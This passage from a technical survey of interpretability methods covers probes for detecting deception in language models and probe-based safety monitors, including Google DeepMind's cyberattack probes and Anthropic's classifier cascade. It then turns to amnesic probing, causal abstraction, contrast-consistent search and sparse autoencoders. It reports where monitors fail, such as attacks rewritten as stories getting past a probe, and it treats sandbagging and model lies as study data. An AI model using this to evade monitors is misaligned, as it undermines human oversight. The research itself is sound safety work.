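| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means that the probe gave the honest answer the higher deception score in about 85% of pairs. Its direction therefore still separated honest from deceptive answers in the new dataset, but with the sign reversed. Across all four model sizes, AUROC on a different dataset ranged from 0.147 to 0.874.

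Kumar also found a likely cue, the instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the supposed lies in the first dataset, the model had answered correctly despite this instruction. The probes detected these cases as well as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They had apparently learned to recognize the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, whether or not the answer was false. A text-only baseline can reveal such a cue only if its input includes the instruction.

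An MLP scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on the first dataset, but the linear probes had already reached 0.998, so there was almost no room for improvement. The direction in which the hidden states vary most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and Kumar also argues from this that a single direction can't represent deception. But an ordinary linear probe reads a single direction too, so the result shows only that the direction of greatest variation is the wrong one.

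Training on more varied data helped here too. Probes trained on plain answers fell to chance when the 27-billion-parameter model answered in styles such as slang or Shakespearean English. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probes' average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a tighter constraint could produce the same benefit. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, using role-play data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and tested them on three other datasets. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model lied to confirm an earlier false account of insider trading, 0.706 when it first reported on the trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95,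 so the hidden states contained the information.

They then restricted the probes to a few principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. They added components one at a time, choosing each by how much it improved results on the target data, and ended up with sets of 8 to 15. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Probes with the same number of weights that used the highest-variance components instead did much worse on both. The restriction worked only when it removed the misleading directions, and finding those required labelled examples from the target datasets.

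Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without target data. A language model looked at the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. With the 19 components it rated best, the AUROC was 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This is promising, though they tested only one model and one source of training data.

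If no single probe works everywhere, a monitor could use several. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested linear probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing a probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit, because a deployed monitor wouldn't know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

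### Probes that monitor deployed models

Companies also use probes to detect harmful requests to their models. These probes can rely on any cue that keeps working, but users' requests vary widely and attackers deliberately change their wording. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes identified malicious requests with at least 99.3% accuracy on four standard test sets, but only 18.0% to 37.0% on "cleaned" versions that controlled for surface patterns. The paper concludes that the probes had relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

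Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained most of their probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts, but Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and their long test prompts of ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is their weighted average over nine test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

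| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
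| Attention within short windows | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

Averaging the linear scores missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. Taking the highest moving average found almost all of them but produced many false alarms. In these results, the standard attention probe raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts but missed 87.88% of the long attacks, whereas Kramár and colleagues say it raises false alarms on long inputs.

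Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced the share of attacks it missed to 1.34%, so the probe's capacity had not been the problem. But training then took 22 times as much compute. The probe chosen for further testing therefore needs only short training prompts. It applies attention within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window. It still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

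Even a small false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones at the selected probe's rates for short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, which accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

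Anthropic built a similar system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose a linear probe that reads the hidden states of every layer, because probes on fewer layers let more attacks through. Reading every layer also gives the probe more capacity. In their example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates, the probe has 188,416 weights, enough in principle to fit any labels on that many examples. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small language model with 4 billion parameters.

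The probe scores a conversation as the model writes, but each training label applies to the whole conversation, which may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and gave the most weight to the positions with the highest averages. The averaging keeps a single odd token from causing an alarm, and the weighting avoids penalizing the probe for low scores on a harmless opening. Removing either step made the probe worse.

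In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then weights the two scores about equally. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and combining them stopped more attacks and used less compute than combining two language-model classifiers.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the rest of the system, which flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Some of those requests may have been truly harmful, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%. An earlier system, which ran a language-model classifier on every conversation, refused slightly less traffic (0.038%) but used about 40 times as much compute. In about 198,000 attempts to break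 the new system, testers found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any of the earlier versions.

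## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe used for monitoring only has to be accurate, but explaining the network's behavior requires knowing what information the network uses. Barez and colleagues describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in hidden states. To find out which of that information the network uses, researchers have to intervene on those states.

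### Information that plays no part in the output

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ for the tense of a sentence and h₂ for its sentiment, and the remaining layers compute the output from h₂ alone. A linear probe can read tense from h₁ with 100% accuracy. Neither a control task nor description length would give a reason to doubt this result, because the network does encode tense, and in the simplest possible way. But a researcher could set h₁ to any value without changing the output.

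In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that trained networks can contain information that doesn't help with their task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some versions of the training data, a property such as tense had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help choose an answer. Probes still recovered the property from these encoders. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors given to the encoders, rather than from the training task. In experiments with synthetic data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied at random.

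Training penalizes wrong outputs, and irrelevant facts in the hidden state usually don't cause them. Different prompts almost always have different hidden states, so facts about the input tend to remain in some form whether or not the network needs them.

A network can also fail to use something it has computed. Mehrafarin and Konstas give an arithmetic question whose answer is 48. The model answered −40 when asked for the answer alone and 80 after writing out its reasoning. Yet substituting some hidden states from that faulty reasoning into the answer-only prompt led to the correct answer.

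For each question, one study averaged the hidden states that produced the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. It then rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Over 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement.

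Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to sort the states, so these figures don't show that the model could have reached 85% unaided. On a yes/no question, a state can also count as successful just by flipping the answer. The evidence is stronger for arithmetic, where a correct answer by chance is unlikely.

### Amnesic probing

If a network uses a property, removing the property from its hidden states should change its predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2021, which they called amnesic probing:

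1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every hidden state. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, replace h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states through the rest of the network and measure how much its predictions change.
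5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states and measure the change again.

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then w·h is 3 and the altered state is (3.2, −2.4). Its weighted sum is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The sum is zero for every altered state, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. The first three steps are a method called iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues developed in 2020 to remove attributes such as gender.

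The comparison with random directions is necessary because the procedure can remove a large part of the hidden state. A probe for 45 part-of-speech tags can remove up to 45 directions per round, so ten rounds could remove 450 of the 768 in the standard version of BERT. Almost any network would make worse predictions after losing that many, so only the damage beyond what random removal causes is evidence about whether the network uses the property.

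Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT's word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed the predictions far more than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, although linear probes could read it well. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property harmed the predictions.

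The result still depends on the probe's capacity. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe performs at chance from the start, so the procedure would stop without removing anything, and the network's nonlinear layers could still use the property. Unchanged predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a property, unless nonlinear probes also fail on the altered states.

Removing a random direction is also a weak control. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of that variation. A probe's direction may capture a lot of it, so removing that direction can lower the network's performance more for reasons unrelated to the property.

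### When removal damages another feature

In 2022, Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised a more serious objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They proved that a probe is likely to use features correlated with the property even when the property's own features alone would give perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated features and can leave part of the property behind.

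Suppose a network classifies reviews as negative or positive, and a researcher wants to know whether it relies on mentions of price. Let h₁ be 1 if a review mentions price and −1 if it doesn't, and let h₂ be 1 if the review is negative and −1 if it is positive. The network uses only h₂. Half the reviews in the probe's training data mention price. Of these, 90% are negative, while 90% of the others are positive.

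The average hidden state is (1, 0.8) for reviews that mention price and (−1, −0.8) for the rest, so a difference-of-means probe uses the direction (1, 0.8). A linear probe with heavy weight decay would use nearly the same one. Removing this direction changes the state of a negative review that mentions price from (1, 1) to (−0.10, 0.12). If the network computes the probability of "negative" as 1/(1 + e^(−5h₂)), that probability falls from 99% to 65%.

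The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network relied on price. The random control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because in a hidden state with thousands of coordinates, removing one random direction changes almost nothing.

The removal also fails to erase the property. The two groups of reviews now have the same average state, so a new linear probe trained with cross-entropy ends at 50% accuracy and the procedure stops. But h₁ is negative for 90% of the reviews that mention price and positive for 90% of those that don't, so a rule based on the sign of h₁ could still classify 90% of them correctly.

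Both errors disappear if the researcher trains the probe on data in which price and sentiment are unrelated, because the difference of means then points in the direction (1, 0). But balanced data help only with correlations the researcher has thought of.

### Swapping a value instead of removing it

Removing information from a representation can show that the network depends on it, but not how the network uses it. Causal abstraction tests the more detailed hypothesis that the network carries out a particular algorithm with particular intermediate variables. In two-digit addition, one such variable is the carry, which records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9.

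An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. During the base run, the researcher replaces the part of the hidden state thought to hold the variable with the same part from the source run, then lets the base run finish. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the researcher has replaced the carry and nothing else, the network should answer 81 instead of 91. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

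It is hard to know what to copy from the source sentence's hidden state. Let a be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let b be 1 for past tense and −1 for present. Suppose a network stores them as h₁ = a − b and h₂ = a + b. Its later layers produce a plural verb if h₁ + h₂ is positive and a past-tense verb if h₂ − h₁ is positive. The correct verb is "were" for the base sentence, which has hidden state (0, 2), and "is" for the source sentence, which has hidden state (0, −2). Replacing only the base sentence's grammatical number with the source's should produce "was".

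| Copied from the source | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 2) | were |
| First coordinate | (0, 2) | were |
| Second coordinate | (0, −2) | is |
| Number, using an alignment map | (−2, 0) | was |

Copying the first coordinate changes nothing, and copying the second also changes the tense. An alignment map solves this problem with a reversible function φ that turns the hidden state into separate variables. Here φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₂ − h₁)/2), a 45° rotation scaled to keep the numbers whole. It turns the base state into (1, 1) and the source state into (−1, −1). Copying the first variable gives (−1, 1), and reversing the map gives the hidden state (−2, 0), for which the network produces "was".

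In a real network, the researcher doesn't know the map. Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, freezes the network, and adjusts φ by gradient descent to minimize:

loss = −Σ log p(y | base input, swap)

Here y is the algorithm's output after the swap, and p is the probability the network assigns to y. This training rewards any map that produces the right output, so a map with enough capacity can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, as a loosely constrained probe can.

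### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is as bad as it could be. If φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite strings of text.
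2. Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that makes the network produce it, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

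The second condition is injectivity, which Sutter and colleagues also prove for transformers with random starting weights. The third condition can fail in theory, because some networks can never rank certain words first, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many hidden states can arise at a layer, even including those produced by swaps in earlier layers. A single coordinate has uncountably many possible values, so the map can give each hidden state a unique number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and therefore the input and the values of the algorithm's variables.

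Suppose the base sentence has the code 0.11 in both coordinates and the source has 0.12 in both. The first coordinate is assigned to the variable, and the second is spare. Swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (0.12, 0.11), which identifies both sentences and therefore determines the algorithm's answer. No real input produces this pair, so the proof can have the map send it to any unused hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer.

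Such a state is always available. The third condition guarantees that at least one state produces each answer, and because the network is continuous, all sufficiently close states produce the same answer. Each answer therefore has uncountably many states, and there are only countably many pairs, so the map can send each pair to a different state and remain reversible.

The resulting map is a giant lookup table that contains the algorithm. The network supplies only a distinct state for each input and a way to produce each output. Perfect interchange-intervention accuracy would then be no evidence of how the network solves the task. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that gradient descent can find it from a limited number of examples.

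### Maps that researchers can actually train

Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. With the simplest, they left the hidden state unchanged and searched for suitable neurons. The second is linear and has the same power as the rotations in the original method. The third is a reversible neural network whose depth and width can vary.

Their first task was hierarchical equality. The input is four vectors of four numbers each, and the network has to determine whether the first two vectors and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. They trained a three-layer MLP to over 99% accuracy and tested whether it computes both equalities as intermediate variables. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy dropped sharply at the third layer, as in the original experiments by Geiger and colleagues. A researcher might infer from this drop that the network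 has finished using the two equalities by that layer. With nonlinear maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer.

The most complex maps also reached over 80% when the MLP had random weights, even though an untrained network doesn't solve the task and so fails the theorem's fifth condition.

All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable and computes everything else from it. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the chance level for two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a reversible network that was too small, because further experiments suggested that the hidden states do encode the first vector. In practice, a trainable map can't match every algorithm, even when a perfect map exists.

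The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

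Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. They could also match the algorithm to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, even though those models never learn the task. Accuracy was lower on these trained versions than on the untrained ones.

As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient for a good match. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the random starting weights onward, though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's.

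These results make a single accuracy figure nearly meaningless, but the curve of accuracy against complexity still distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, as codelength did with probes. Sutter and colleagues compare their problem to the debate over probes, and note that researchers in that debate never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. They describe a "non-linear representation dilemma", in which linear maps may miss what the network encodes but unrestricted maps can find anything.

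They are inclined to think the close match between the accuracy of linear maps and the model's performance supports linear representations, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

### Restricting the map or requiring it to generalize

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof amounts to overfitting, which held-out data might be expected to expose. But the maps they trained also worked on unseen test data, so the maps had not simply memorized individual pairs of inputs. They report as a limitation that they can't explain this result.

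However, the nonlinear maps had low test accuracy on indirect object identification when the training and test sentences used different names. The maps had apparently learned how the network represents particular names, which works on new sentences only if they contain those names. As with part-of-speech probes that memorize words, the remedy is to split the data so that whatever the map could memorize doesn't appear in both the training and test sets.

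If a map fails on new names, we have reason to reject it, but success wouldn't prove that the network implements the algorithm. A large map could itself learn a general rule for comparing any two names, just as a large probe can learn to parse.

Others defend restricting the map to linear ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. The clear nonlinear case they cite comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. If large language models rarely store variables nonlinearly, a search limited to linear maps will miss few of them.

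This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most searches have used linear maps, which can't find nonlinear variables. The two sides also disagree about which representations are nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues count the circle of weekdays as nonlinear, while Geiger, Harding and Icard call it linear but multidimensional. An alignment map could capture that circle by applying a rotation and then swapping two coordinates together, so the circle gives no reason to allow nonlinear maps.

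*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concedes that its measure of causal abstraction doesn't prevent researchers from making an alignment map complex enough to pass. It names three partial remedies: giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level ones, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The third is useful only if the map is also restricted, because the unrestricted map in Sutter and colleagues' proof already gives the right output when a researcher swaps several variables together.

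### Misleading subspaces with linear maps

A linear map can't match every algorithm, but it can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how. Suppose that h₁ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the later layers use only h₂. For every ordinary input h₂ is 0, but a positive value would push the output toward a plural verb and a negative value toward a singular one. Copying either coordinate from one input to another has no effect on the output.

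Now suppose a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the source state (−1, 0) into the base state (1, 0). This moves the base state by (−1, −1) to (0, −1), and the output shifts toward a singular verb. The intervention has used information from the first coordinate, which the network ignores, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

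Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention is not misleading just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. A network might store grammatical number along the diagonal, with states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while later layers read only the second coordinate. Copying the diagonal component still transfers the information those layers use, even though half of the direction is irrelevant to them.

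Copying h₂ alone has no effect in the first network, because h₂ is always 0 there, but it changes the verb in the second. A researcher who can identify the part of the representation that the later layers read can therefore distinguish the illusion from the genuine case by checking whether that part already varies with the property.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that similar errors can occur when no coordinate is silent or ignored. They chose an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". They then trained maps on Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number agreement correctly.

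A small example shows how a linear map can make this work. Let h₁ be the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and h₂ its number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). Take the reversible linear map φ(h) = (h₁, h₂ − h₁). It turns the state for "man", (−1, −1), into (−1, 0), and the state for "woman", (1, −1), into (1, −2). Copying the first variable from "woman" to "man" gives (1, 0). Reversing the map then adds gender to number, which the network itself never does. The result is (1, 1), the state for a feminine plural subject, so the network produces "are".

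*Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature and proves that it can arise under fairly ordinary conditions. One direction in the hidden state must separate the two groups of inputs, another must control the output, and the groups must be compact enough and far enough apart. An invertible linear map can then turn differences along the first direction into large enough movements along the second. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

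The experiments used maps that rotate the whole hidden state and then apply an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of its coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. On Pythia-1B, copying one coordinate made the verb's number depend strongly on gender. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

A second experiment tested the much more plausible hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry variable in addition. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but slightly more flexible maps found a two-dimensional subspace for it. This subspace could control the model's answer, but the model hardly relied on it. Removing it lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at an average of 99.12%. Without this test, a researcher might have taken the flexible maps' success as a discovery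 that rotations had missed.

This is strong evidence against the supposed discovery, though not conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The discovery is also doubtful because the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. The model may still compute a carry in some other form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

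The positions of unaltered hidden states provide a further check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions of the map where the network produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the two groups of inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output, and both groups lay together in a region where the output didn't change.

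An absurd algorithm can also serve as a control task for causal methods. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts adapted Hewitt and Liang's controls to such methods in 2024. A researcher who claims to have found a carry could train a second map of the same kind, with the same amount of data, to fit an algorithm in which the carry adds 7 instead of 10. If both maps score about equally well, the first map's accuracy is little evidence that the network uses a carry.

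## Setting the constraint when features are found without labels

Probing and causal alignment both start with a property or algorithm the researcher has chosen. Other methods search the hidden states for features without labels. These methods have no accuracy to maximize, so the training objective has to define what counts as a good feature. If many different features satisfy that objective, finding one reveals as little about the network as the success of a loosely constrained probe.

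### A truth probe without truth labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a language model represents as true without using human labels or the model's own answers. CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It relies on exactly one of the two being true, without knowing which.

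Let h⁺ be the hidden state for the "Yes" statement and h⁻ the one for the "No" statement. A linear probe gives each a probability of being true, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average over all pairs of:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero. The method answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

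A probe that reads only the last word, giving every "Yes" statement 1 and every "No" statement 0, would also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore first subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A probe that swaps true and false has a loss of zero too. They left this ambiguity unresolved in their evaluation and scored each probe by whichever interpretation of its output was more accurate, so no score could fall below 50%.

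Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced "yes" and "no". Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can find correct answers that a model doesn't give. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the errors in it.

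Another of their results casts doubt on how much the objective matters. They took the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and classified questions by the direction along which these differences varied most. This method ignores consistency and confidence, yet it scored 70.1%. CCS also sometimes did well after training on a single pair. In a hidden state with thousands of coordinates, countless directions satisfy the objective for one pair, so something other than the objective must have favored a direction related to truth.

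### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the objective isn't specific to truth. Let x be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p⁺ = x and p⁻ = 1 − x makes both terms of the loss zero, because the two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

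A second theorem covers probes that are not fully certain. Suppose a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, so its answer is "yes". Replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 changes the answer to "no" but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term also stays the same if it penalizes distance from 1 as well as from 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original loss. A researcher could turn any probe into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss by making this replacement on any set of questions.

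These proofs show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. An unrestricted probe could express all of them if every statement has its own hidden state. The feature CCS selects therefore depends in large part on the probe's linear form and the training procedure.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS selects by adding distractors to the prompts. In the first experiment, they asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50% for CCS and two standard clustering methods, all applied to the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The clustering methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

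The linear constraint makes this result more surprising. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both statements in a pair the same high probability, which the objective penalizes heavily. To satisfy the objective, a probe must give different outputs for the two statements, and the random word must determine which output is higher. This is the exclusive-or of the word and the proposed answer, so a linear probe can find it only if the hidden state already contains that combination along some direction. The success of the "Banana" probes implies that Chinchilla's hidden states contained it.

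In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the proposed answer, without representing Alice's beliefs.

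A third experiment removed that simple cue. The prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies, but didn't state her answer to the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers she would give about companies, while classifying other topics relatively well. The clustering methods remained accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a clear effect only with five sentences of Alice's opinion, compared with one for Chinchilla.

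Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained the right answers in linear form. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to the false assumption that truth becomes the most prominent remaining difference within a pair once the method removes the effect of "Yes" and "No".

Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns a possible defence: only a few features in a model behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and identify the right one. They reply that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs could be logically consistent. Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement remains open. However, adding more rules of logic to the objective would not by itself separate a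 model's beliefs from those it attributes to someone else.

### Sparse autoencoders

CCS looks for one feature with a particular logical structure. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands of features at once and assumes only that each hidden state combines a few of them. It has two steps:

z = g(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first step, the encoder, turns the hidden state h into a longer list z of feature activations, where g sets negative values to zero. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its activation. The directions are the columns of W₂, and together they form the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as the average of:

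‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. The number λ sets the balance, much as it did in the loss for Pareto probing. If a hidden state contains a single feature with strength a, the best activation is a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and one weaker than 0.5 gets none. A larger λ therefore means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. (This holds only if each direction has a fixed length. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.)

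A common alternative, called TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses it on a transformer trained on neural data. The TopK loss contains only the reconstruction error, because k fixes the sparsity directly.

The other main choice is the size of the dictionary, which is typically 16 to 64 times the length of the hidden state. Both settings limit what a sparse autoencoder can do, and extreme values of either make it useless. If any number of features could be active at once, two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, would reconstruct every hidden state perfectly but would be no easier to read than the coordinates. If the dictionary could be any size, each hidden state could have its own feature, and reconstruction would again be perfect with only one feature active at a time. But the dictionary would then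 be a lookup table, like a probe that has memorized its training examples.

### How a feature splits

A small example shows why a larger dictionary changes which features appear. Suppose a network has the hidden state (3, 1) for "guitar" and (3, −1) for "violin", and the words are equally common. The first coordinate marks string instruments, and the second distinguishes guitars from violins. Let λ be 1, omitting the constants b₁ and b₂.

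| Dictionary | Active per word | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "String instrument" | 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| "String instrument", "guitar-like", "violin-like" | 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| "Guitar", "violin" | 1 | 0.25 | 2.66 | 2.91 |

If the dictionary can hold only one feature, the best direction is (1, 0), which responds to both words. With two features, the loss is lowest when they point along (3, 1) and (3, −1). The general feature, "string instrument", has then split into two specific ones and is no longer in the dictionary.

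The dictionary in the middle row describes the network better because it keeps the general category and adds the distinction. It still scores worse because it needs two active features per word, and the penalty on 3 and 1 separately is greater than the penalty on their combined length, √10. The preference for splitting comes from the penalty, so it would be the same even if the network's later layers used only the first coordinate.

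Splitting also affects probes. A probe for string instruments needs one feature from the small dictionary but two from the larger one, and it will miss every violin if it uses only "guitar". Barez and colleagues list splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and dictionaries that change with the random starting weights.

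### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Real networks don't come with a list of their true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from a known list. Each state had 100 coordinates and combined an average of 20 of the 3,200 features. They gave four designs of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, then checked how many of the true features each one recovered.

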